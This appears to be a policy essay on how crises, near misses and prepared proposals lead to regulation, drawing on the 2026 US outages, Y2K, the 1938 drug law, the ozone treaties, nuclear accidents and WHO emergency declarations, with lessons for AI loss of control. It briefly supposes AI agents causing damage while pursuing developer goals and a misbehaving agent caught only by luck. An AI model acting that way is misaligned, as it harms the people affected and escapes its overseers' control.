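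She distinguished four kinds of cause. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a Maricopa Community Colleges policy textbook, lists them as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. The table applies them to an imaginary failure at a bank.

| Kind of cause | Meaning | A possible account of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody directed what happened or wanted the result | Lightning damaged a data centre |
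| Mechanical | A machine or a person following instructions carried out someone else's purpose | A program froze accounts exactly as its designers had specified |
| Inadvertent | Someone acted deliberately, but with harmful side effects | Engineers installed a security update that clashed with older software |
| Intentional | Someone acted deliberately and wanted the result | A criminal group disabled the bank to demand a ransom |

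The same facts often support more than one account. After the lightning strike, a critic could point out that the bank had saved money by not building a second data centre. The event would then count as an inadvertent harm rather than an accident, and a regulator could require banks to build one. Companies and officials who want to avoid new rules have an incentive to keep calling the event an accident.

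AI agents make the categories harder to apply. If an agent causes damage while pursuing a goal that its developer set, the developer may call the result inadvertent, while others say that the developer knowingly took the risk. Others may treat the agent as if it had intentions of its own. Each account implies a different remedy, such as better testing, legal liability or a halt in development, so people who agree that AI caused the damage may still disagree about what to do.

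### The American outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 did visible harm but had no clear cause. On Thursday 12 November, a Microsoft outage interrupted email and other services for more than five hours. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four and a half hours, the longest such stop since 11 September 2001. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had separate failures on Monday. On Tuesday, the National Security Agency's internal network and several Apple services went down.

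The ground stop alone met most of Birkland's criteria. It was sudden and extremely rare, and passengers and politicians learned of it at the same time. Estimates of cancelled flights range from more than 18,000 (Reuters, cited in Outlook India's *US Outages 2026*, 2026) to nearly 20,000 (Richman and Worcester, *NSA’s internal communications system goes down*, 2026).

On Monday evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on Fox News that an unnamed technology expert had told him the outages might have been caused by "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The theory was that programs that write and repair their own code had set off changes faster than older systems could handle. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense" to him. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. He added that the government's cybersecurity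 agency had assessed them as unrelated to one another.

His reasoning went wrong at the last step because evidence against an attack leaves many possible explanations, most of them much more common than runaway software. He offered no technical evidence for the one he repeated. The claim became stronger as it spread. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) turned a remark about what an expert believed into a statement of what was likely.

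Investigators and companies gave more ordinary explanations. Outlook India reports that the FAA investigation focused on a router that a contractor, L3Harris, had installed at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The installation led to around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded a government network and affected 17 of the agency's 22 en route air traffic centres. Investigators had not yet established why the router had this effect. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a network capacity problem. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that Microsoft also said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage.

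The National Security Agency said that its network had degraded during routine maintenance. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the failure to software patches for a vulnerability that someone had discovered with the help of AI the month before. The two explanations are compatible if the maintenance included installing the patches. On Clayton's account, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find a dangerous flaw that people then hurried to repair. In Stone's terms this is an inadvertent harm, and it supports better maintenance at least as well as it supports limits on AI.

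The ground stop was exceptional, but the other failures around it are weak evidence of a common cause. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", but such runs may not be rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that on any weekday there is a 1-in-5 chance of an outage that makes national news. The chance of four such weekdays in a row is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. With about 260 weekdays in a year, a run like that would begin roughly once every two and a half years. But journalists look harder for outages after a big one. If this raises the chance to 2 in 5 on each of the next three weekdays, the probability becomes 1/5 × (2/5)³, or about 1 in 78, and such runs would begin about three times a year.

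As of 18 November, the administration had mainly offered reassurance. President Trump said the situation was "fine", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents unsettling but unrelated. It is too early to say whether new rules will follow. The investigators' explanations support requirements for backup systems and careful upgrades, while only Mullin's unsupported theory supports controls on frontier AI. A real AI failure could draw the same response if its early symptoms resembled an ordinary fault. Officials who blame AI without evidence may also find it harder to persuade people when they do have evidence.

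### Why near misses can reassure

The harm in November was mostly inconvenience, and many AI incidents cause even less. Advocates of regulation often describe these incidents as near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Experiments suggest that people often focus on the fact that a near miss ended without serious harm, while advocates expect them to think about how bad the outcome could have been.

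Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options because the situation felt less dangerous, even if their estimate of the statistical risk stayed the same.

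A lucky escape is usually poor evidence of safety. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance of a severe storm flooding her house is equally likely to be 10% or 5%. One storm passes and the house stays dry. That outcome had a 90% probability under the first assumption and 95% under the second, so her belief in the higher risk should fall from 50% to 90/(90 + 95), or about 49%. If she cancels her flood insurance because the house stayed dry, she is giving one storm far too much weight.

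Research on floods and hurricanes found that people who had been through a near miss took fewer precautions against later threats, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011). The researchers saw this effect in professional risk experts as well as the general public.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health professionals, calls a near miss "resilient" when it is seen as an accident prevented by good work and "vulnerable" when it is seen as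 one prevented by luck. The article considers the first, more reassuring interpretation much more common among the public.

An AI company that stops a misbehaving agent can truthfully present the incident as evidence of resilience. To convince people that it showed vulnerability instead, someone has to identify what nearly went wrong, for example that the engineers noticed the agent only because it made an unrelated mistake. That usually requires access to the company's records. The experiments on near misses are good evidence that people's reactions depend on how an incident is interpreted. They are only suggestive evidence about laws, because they studied individual choices about storms and projects, and a legislature has specialist staff and committees who may interpret an incident differently.

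### Y2K: mobilisation without an event

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, shows that governments can act without a disaster or even a near miss. For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 might subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. Specialists feared that such errors would disrupt banks, power companies and government payments at once.

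The response to Y2K began well before 2000. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work across the American government. In October, Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the problem. The US Commerce Department estimated in late 1999 that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on Y2K between 1995 and 2001. This was a mobilisation on the four-step scale, even though no catastrophe had prompted it.

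Several features of the Year 2000 computer problem prompted action without a triggering event. Everyone knew the deadline and no government could postpone it, so attention grew as the date approached instead of declining after a peak. An engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, which left little room to dispute that the fault was real. The repair was tedious, but programmers knew how to do it. An organisation that ignored the problem would suffer many of the consequences itself, and hardly anyone profited from keeping two-digit years.

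Loss of control over AI lacks most of these features. It has no agreed date, and nobody has a fix known to work on more capable systems. Tests can reproduce particular kinds of misbehaviour, but critics can reasonably question whether the results predict behaviour outside the test. The capabilities that create the risk are also profitable, unlike the two-digit years that caused the Y2K problem. A dated forecast or legal deadline could create some of the missing pressure to act, but forecasters can revise their forecasts and legislatures can postpone their deadlines.

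Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the Y2K danger had been a hoax. They noted that some countries, such as Italy, had prepared much less than the United States and also avoided serious trouble. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Some of the money may have been wasted, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the repairs were needed, because little would have gone wrong whether they had worked or had never been necessary.

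## Proposals prepared before the crisis

Y2K was unusual because programmers already knew the remedy. After most alarms, officials have to find one, and writing a law usually takes longer than public attention lasts. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major policy changes therefore tend to rely on proposals developed before the crisis. His account, now called the multiple streams framework, is one of the most widely used theories of policymaking. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024) report in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that reviewers found 645 English-language journal articles applying it between 2000 and 2022.

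### Problem, proposal and politics

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, published in 1972 by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), they thought problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist separately and meet unpredictably. They disputed that organisations first identify a problem and then look for a solution. For example, a city engineer might want a tram line for years, and offer it as the answer to unemployment one year and to air pollution the next.

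Kingdon applied this idea to the American federal government and described three "streams". In the problem stream, a condition becomes a problem once officials think they should do something about it. Officials tend to notice changes more than levels. For example, a steady unemployment rate of 10% attracts little notice, but a jump from 6% to 10% attracts attention (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). A focusing event can also draw officials' attention to a condition, as can evidence that an existing programme has failed.

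The policy stream consists of proposals that civil servants, academics and interest groups suggest, criticise and combine, often for years. According to *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022), a proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the values of the specialists who discuss it, and has some chance of winning a majority.

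The politics stream covers who holds office, what parties and interest groups want, and the "national mood". Kingdon used this term to mean politicians' impression of public opinion, which may differ from the polls.

During a policy window, someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. Some windows are predictable, such as elections and annual budgets, while others follow accidents. Most close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who try to use them policy entrepreneurs. They work inside or outside government and spend time, money or reputation promoting a proposal, but they cannot create the opportunity. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) quotes his description of them as "surfers waiting for the big wave".

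Suppose the fire service in the town with the burning battery installation had drafted a rule on minimum distances three years before the fire, and the ministry had shelved it because of the cost. In the week after the fire, the fire chief could give the minister a finished text and a cost estimate. Without the draft, the ministry would need months to write one, and by then the minister might be dealing with a hospital strike. The chief would still need a minister or legislator willing to build a majority, usually by making concessions.

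A proposal drafted before an accident saves time afterward, and it may also keep officials interested in the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis note that policymakers may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know that a solution exists.

### Whether anyone can find the streams in hindsight

Every law addresses a problem, comes from a draft and has a politician who wanted it, so a historian can always find all three after a law has passed. If no law passed, the historian can say that one of the three was missing. The political scientist Paul Sabatier complained that policy windows seemed to appear as a *deus ex machina*, a device that authors introduce afterwards to make the story work.

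The complaint applies to much of the research. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, most of which a leading advocate of the framework had listed as good examples. Few of the studies connected their findings to wider theories of policymaking, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. Specialists also disagree about basic definitions. Cairney and Zahariadis write that a window can open when a solution becomes more acceptable, but Herweg and colleagues write that only a problem or a change in politics can open one.

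Defenders have replied with hypotheses that could be proved false. The central one is that an issue is more likely to rise on the agenda if a window opens, all three streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for researchers by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, suggests how to check each part. For instance, the policy stream is ready if at least one proposal meets the criteria for survival. The guide also urges researchers to look for windows that opened without bringing change, which is the most direct answer to Sabatier. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede that careless authors can still tell stories instead of testing hypotheses.

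These replies make the framework testable but not precise, since "favourable politics" remains hard to identify before a vote. It is much easier to check whether a proposal existed, because drafts and committee hearings have dates. If a proposal predates a disaster, a historian cannot have imagined it afterwards, but that does not prove the proposal mattered.

Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, raises a different objection, arguing that Kingdon's framework neglects situations of high uncertainty, where knowledge is lacking. The framework is about ambiguity, where people can reasonably see the same facts in different ways. The objection is relevant to loss of control over AI because a draft law can be ready for a vote while nobody knows whether the safeguards it requires would work.

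### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

The American food and drug law of 1906 allowed the government to prosecute sellers of adulterated or falsely labelled medicines. It did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe or, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, to get formal approval before selling a new one. In 1933, after Franklin Roosevelt became president, officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped prepare a replacement law. The FDA history page *Part II* lists the changes they sought, including quality standards for food, a ban on false claims about what drugs could cure, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising.

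Congressional committees held hearings on versions of the bill in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but none became law. Manufacturers and advertisers fought it, many newspapers feared losing advertising revenue, and Roosevelt gave it little priority. Its supporters kept working. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, describes how women's groups and an FDA exhibition of harmful products, which became known as the "American Chamber of Horrors", built support for it.

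In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely as a tablet against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture on animals. It killed 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA lists deaths in 15 states, from Virginia to California. Inspectors could seize the product only because it was misbranded. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, but the company could have legally sold the same mixture as a "solution".

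Reports of the deaths reached Washington in mid-October 1937. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about 250 days later and five years after the first version of the bill. Starting immediately, the act required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress later strengthened it, so the episode easily passes the two-year check and counts as a mobilisation.

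Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) contrasts the act's history with a familiar "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to regulate. Officials had to do a good deal of work before they could use the deaths to support a particular law. The company's owner denied responsibility and said nobody could have foreseen the result. An official report, described in MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, presented the deaths as avoidable and as proof that the law had to change. It included a letter from a bereaved mother, Maise Nidiffer, with a photograph. In Stone's terms, the company treated the deaths as accidental, while the government treated them as inadvertent, the result of a decision to sell an untested drug.

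The bill's supporters then redrafted it. The requirement for evidence of safety before sale, the part of the act most closely tied to the deaths, had not been among the main aims in 1933, so the years of preparation supplied only part of the remedy. They had produced a bill that committees already understood, a Senate sponsor and organised supporters, and the FDA could add the new requirement to the bill within weeks. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the agency, describes FDA officials as exploiting opportunities to expand their influence, which is a critic's description of what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs.

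Other factors besides the deaths helped the bill pass. The Senate had already passed a version in March 1937. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA, removing one of the main reasons for opposing the bill. Some new food and drug law might well have passed without the elixir, but it would have been much less likely to require evidence of safety before sale.

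### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, were rising into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland were predicting damage that nobody had yet measured.

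The chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade, with partial success. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the science but promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and companies cut back their research on substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely.

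The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought scientists together and organised treaty negotiations. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. On 16 May, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments had adopted the convention 55 days before the scientists published, although AI Impacts counts it among the results of their discovery.

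The Montreal Protocol, which did limit CFCs, followed on 16 September 1987, 853 days after the report on the hole and more than thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. It took effect on 1 January 1989. Its original terms required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

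Preparation clearly mattered here, but UNEP, the substitutes and DuPont did not contribute equally. UNEP's part is the easiest to establish because much of it came before the ozone hole was discovered. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention, they also asked UNEP to organise talks on a protocol, which they aimed to adopt in 1987 if possible. The ozone hole therefore had little effect on the date of the Montreal conference, though it may have had more effect on the outcome, since earlier talks had stalled over whether and how to control CFCs. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP, then brokered many of the compromises.

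In 1986 DuPont said that it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so negotiators in 1987 had only a credible forecast. That may have been enough, because a treaty that cut use gradually did not need every replacement on its first day. Some accounts say DuPont changed sides because it had profitable substitutes ready, which overstates how ready they were.

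DuPont's decision in 1986 to accept international limits on CFCs mattered mainly in Washington. It divided the opposition and made it easier for officials such as Secretary of State George Shultz to win the support of the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation. But the company was partly responding to regulation it already expected. A lawsuit had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on new CFC rules, and American producers preferred a treaty to a national law because a treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont had also not yet accepted a phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop.

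The treaty is also evidence that governments can act before a cause is settled. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole to find out whether chlorine from CFCs was responsible. On 30 September, two weeks after governments had adopted the protocol, the scientists announced strong evidence that it was. Negotiators had based their decision on the general theory of ozone depletion, which most scientists accepted by then, and on the risk of waiting.

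### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The three best-known nuclear power plant accidents led to different kinds of action. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that promotes nuclear power and sets safety standards for it, already existed when each one happened.

| Accident | Harm outside the country | Main international response | Time from accident |
|---|---|---|---|
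| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | None measured | Safety reviews for countries that ask for them | About three years |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions | 153 days |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Slight | A non-binding action plan | 195 days |

The Three Mile Island accident led to major changes in how the United States regulates and runs nuclear plants. About 140,000 people left the area voluntarily, although AI Impacts describes the harm from the accident as too small to measure. A presidential commission reported in October 1979, and the regulator tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance. The companies fund INPO, which relies heavily on operators to put pressure on one another.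 Foreign governments asked for information and reviewed their own plants, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only under Swedish pressure, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected radiation on 28 April. On 26 September an IAEA conference adopted one convention that obliges countries to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and another on emergency assistance. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, 184 days after the explosion. The conventions took only weeks to draft, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Plant operators later founded a worldwide association modelled on INPO, which had been created after an earlier accident.

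Fukushima and Chernobyl both have the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents. Yet after Fukushima, the IAEA's members adopted only an unenforceable action plan. Some national responses went much further. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany's parliament voted on 30 June 2011, 111 days after the accident, to close every reactor by the end of 2022. It could return to an existing policy, because an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

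Having a trusted agency, the IAEA, probably explains why treaties came so quickly after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both sides in the Cold War accepted the agency's experts. But the IAEA was available each time, so it cannot by itself explain why only Chernobyl brought treaties. Negotiations without such a body often take years, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did, from 1973 to 1982. Governments can still move quickly without one. They negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 14 months, outside the usual disarmament forum.

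Cross-border harm fits the pattern better. The United States could correct the faults revealed by Three Mile Island alone, but after Chernobyl, Sweden and its neighbours saw that no general treaty obliged a country to warn them of a nuclear accident. Fukushima did little harm abroad, and diplomats may have agreed to less after it partly because their predecessors had already closed the most obvious gap in 1986 by creating a duty to warn.

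The size of the request also mattered. Promising to report an accident is easy for a government and doesn't restrict its reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets general duties for running nuclear plants, came only in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. It followed the same accident and came through the same agency but required more of governments, although the end of the Cold War had also changed the politics in the meantime. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen that convention, including safety improvements at existing plants. In February 2015 the convention's members settled for a nonbinding declaration with similar aims.

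Three accidents are too few to separate these explanations with confidence. The Swiss amendment is still important because it was a finished proposal, backed by a trusted agency soon after a disaster, and it failed. A draft prepared in advance can shorten the work after a crisis, but it does not make countries with many old reactors willing to pay for upgrades.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

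Policy writers who reviewed these nuclear accidents, the ozone treaties and COVID-19 for lessons about AI have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

1. An institution already exists with technical expertise and enough standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders and affects several countries directly.
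4. Governments have political incentives to cooperate.
5. A technical or legal response is ready for use.

Most of this is Kingdon's framework adapted to diplomacy. A clear cause and shared harm make the problem hard to dismiss, incentives are part of the politics, and a ready response is a proposal. The main addition is the institution, which can keep a proposal under consideration between crises and provide a place to negotiate when the next crisis comes.

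The ozone treaty suggests that not every condition is necessary, because governments signed it before scientists confirmed what caused the hole. An institution is not sufficient either. The World Health Organization was over seventy years old when COVID-19 appeared, and its members still needed more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Political incentives are the hardest condition to use in a forecast. Inferring from a signed treaty that governments had reason to cooperate only repeats the mistake that Sabatier complained about.

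The reviewers warn that the conditions on their list overlap and depend on political circumstances that could easily have been different, and they call the result a rough map rather than a predictive model. They chose well-documented episodes that people in AI governance often mention, so the cases can suggest conditions for agreement but cannot show how often those conditions lead to it. They name acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia among the cases that later research could add.

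They expect AI to do poorly on several of the five. No international body for AI combines deep technical expertise with the standing to convene rival powers, as the IAEA did in 1986. Attribution may also be harder than after Chernobyl, when scientists could trace the fallout over Sweden to a reactor. Competition between governments could then keep them from agreeing even on the facts.

The reviewers therefore recommend preparing small, separate proposals that governments can adopt after minor incidents and extend later. The nuclear record partly supports this advice, because the modest conventions of 1986 passed quickly while the more demanding one took eight years. A draft agreement to notify other governments of serious AI incidents would be the closest equivalent to the guidelines the IAEA had ready before Chernobyl. Governments might sign it largely because it would not limit what companies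 may build.

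## Official declarations of emergency: the pandemic record and the AI counterpart

A duty to notify gives other governments information about an incident, but someone still has to judge how serious it is and tell the public. For disease outbreaks, that job belongs to the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), who can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO declared one over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and most of the world had closed down by the end of March. The evidence that the declaration brought about the closures is weak, although people often remember this period as proof that such declarations work. If it did bring them about, an official with a similar power over AI would be worth having.

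### What a PHEIC obliges countries to do

The power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed weaknesses in the older rules. The regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

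The country where the outbreak begins is supposed to start the process. Its health authorities must assess an urgent event within 48 hours and, if it could be a PHEIC, notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. An event qualifies for notification if it meets at least two of four conditions: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Unexplained pneumonia in a busy port could qualify before anyone had died. The Director-General then consults the affected country and asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts to advise, but neither can veto a declaration.

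WHO can also learn of an outbreak without waiting for a government to report it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states had requested, describes three ways that news of the pneumonia in Wuhan reached WHO, all relying on information that was already public. Taiwan's disease control agency contacted WHO after seeing media reports, a public disease-monitoring site carried an alert, and WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. A fact sheet from WHO (2020) gives a simpler account, crediting China with reporting the pneumonia on 31 December 2019.

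A declaration carries few obligations. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but the regulations define these as non-binding advice, so no government has to close a school or spend money. The duties to watch for outbreaks and report them apply with or without an emergency. A declaration also lets WHO share with all governments information that one of them gave it in confidence. Countries can go further than WHO advises, but they must give WHO their reasons if their measures significantly disrupt international traffic.

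Calling an outbreak a pandemic had even less legal effect in 2020, because the regulations did not use or define the word. WHO's statement on 11 March that COVID-19 was a pandemic therefore changed nobody's duties. The PHEIC was already the highest alert WHO could issue, but the panel found that many people did not understand this and kept pressing WHO to use the more familiar word "pandemic".

Governments have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines it as a PHEIC in which a communicable disease requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The disease must also meet, or be at high risk of meeting, three conditions: it spreads widely within several countries, exceeds the capacity of their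 health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. The Director-General could therefore declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven countries rejected them, including the United States, although seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first. The new tier is mainly a clearer signal, since it does not oblige governments to order closures either. During the negotiations, governments turned down a proposed "early action alert" for events too minor for a PHEIC.

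### H1N1, Ebola and the two ways to be wrong

WHO was quick with H1N1 influenza in 2009 and slow with Ebola in 2014, and attracted severe criticism both times.

| Outbreak | PHEIC declared | Days since WHO first heard from a government | Situation at the time | Main complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 7 | Cases in three countries | WHO exaggerated |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 138 | More than 900 deaths | WHO waited too long |
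| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | Most governments did not respond |

The H1N1 declaration was the first PHEIC. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, critics accused WHO of fuelling public fear when few countries had cases. On 11 June 2009 WHO raised its separate influenza alert to the highest phase, which meant a pandemic. This activated contracts that several governments had signed with vaccine manufacturers, so it had immediate consequences, unlike the statement of March 2020. Most infections were mild, and governments were left with millions of unwanted doses. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of overstating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. An independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised WHO for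 keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

The disease was also more harmful than the critics assumed. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but many people who die of influenza are never tested. A 2013 study sponsored by WHO estimated that H1N1 killed about as many people as seasonal influenza but took more years of life because its victims were younger.

Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. It announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the epidemic was out of control, but the Director-General did not declare a PHEIC until August. Internal messages later made public showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The encyclopedia article *International Health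 Regulations* reports that seven reviews identified poor compliance with the regulations as a major reason for the slow response. It adds that many governments and companies restricted trade and travel as public concern grew, which countries have good reason to fear when deciding whether to report an outbreak.

Large-scale help for West Africa followed the declaration fairly quickly. In mid-September the United States promised to send about 3,000 troops, and the United Nations set up an emergency mission. But by then an air traveler had carried the virus to Nigeria and American aid workers had been infected, so the declaration was only one of several reasons for foreign governments to act.

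Criticism of WHO's 2009 declaration may have made the agency more cautious in 2014, although it had also cut its outbreak staff in between. An official who wants to avoid blame has reason to wait too long. Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary declaration does 1 unit of harm and a failure to declare a real emergency does 20. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, declaring has an expected harm of 1 − *p* and waiting has an expected harm of 20*p*. Declaring is better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. It is therefore the right choice at a probability of 10%, even though nine out of ten such declarations will look like false alarms. An official who expects equal blame for both mistakes will wait until the probability passes 50%.

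### The 41 days after the COVID-19 declaration

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree whether to recommend a PHEIC. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by then. The committee met again the following week and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General made on 30 January. He called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later.

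| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 5 | 4 February | WHO reports 20,471 cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries |
| 24 | 23 February | Italy seals off eleven northern towns after finding local outbreaks |
| 34 | 4 March | Italy orders all its schools to close |
| 39 | 9 March | Italy extends its stay-at-home order to the whole country |
| 41 | 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

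When the Emergency Committee recommended the declaration, it said countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they detected cases early, isolated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. It did not recommend travel restrictions. Some governments acted quickly anyway. From 2 February, for example, the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. But according to the panel, only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response, and a handful did so before they had a confirmed case.

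The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two explanations. Most governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and waiting seemed less harmful than acting while the danger remained uncertain. Countries that had suffered badly from SARS tended to do better because they had since created central health agencies and clear chains of command. This fits Kingdon's argument about proposals prepared in advance, because the same declaration was more useful to a government that already had a plan.

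Looking only at PHEICs for famous diseases would repeat the selection error that Geddes described, but WHO publishes every declaration. Its Directors-General declared eight between 2009 and 2024: one each for H1N1, polio, Zika and COVID-19, and two each for Ebola and mpox. Only COVID-19 led to general closures across much of the world, and the other emergencies did not call for them. A PHEIC is therefore not sufficient for mass mobilisation. It is not necessary either, since China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, a week before the COVID-19 declaration.

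### Whether the declaration caused the closures

Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote (2021), in *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected the dates on which countries closed their schools nationwide. In their summary data, the earliest closure came 20 days after the PHEIC was declared, and the average was 45 days after, in the middle of March. If the declaration had been the main cause of the closures, many of them should have come in early February. Despite these dates, the paper reports that countries were 42 times more likely to close schools ten days after the declaration than seven days after it, and concludes that governments acted very rapidly.

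The figure of 42 comes from a curve fitted to the whole period, in which the daily rate of closure is proportional to *t*^(*ρ* − 1), where *t* is the number of days since the declaration and *ρ* measures how steeply the rate increases. A 42-fold rise between day 7 and day 10 implies that *ρ* is about 11.5, since (10/7)^10.5 is about 42. By the same formula, the rate on day 45 was about 7 million times the rate on day 10. The fitted rates on days 7 and 10 were therefore both close to zero. Any sudden wave of closures in mid-March would have produced a similar curve, whatever its cause.

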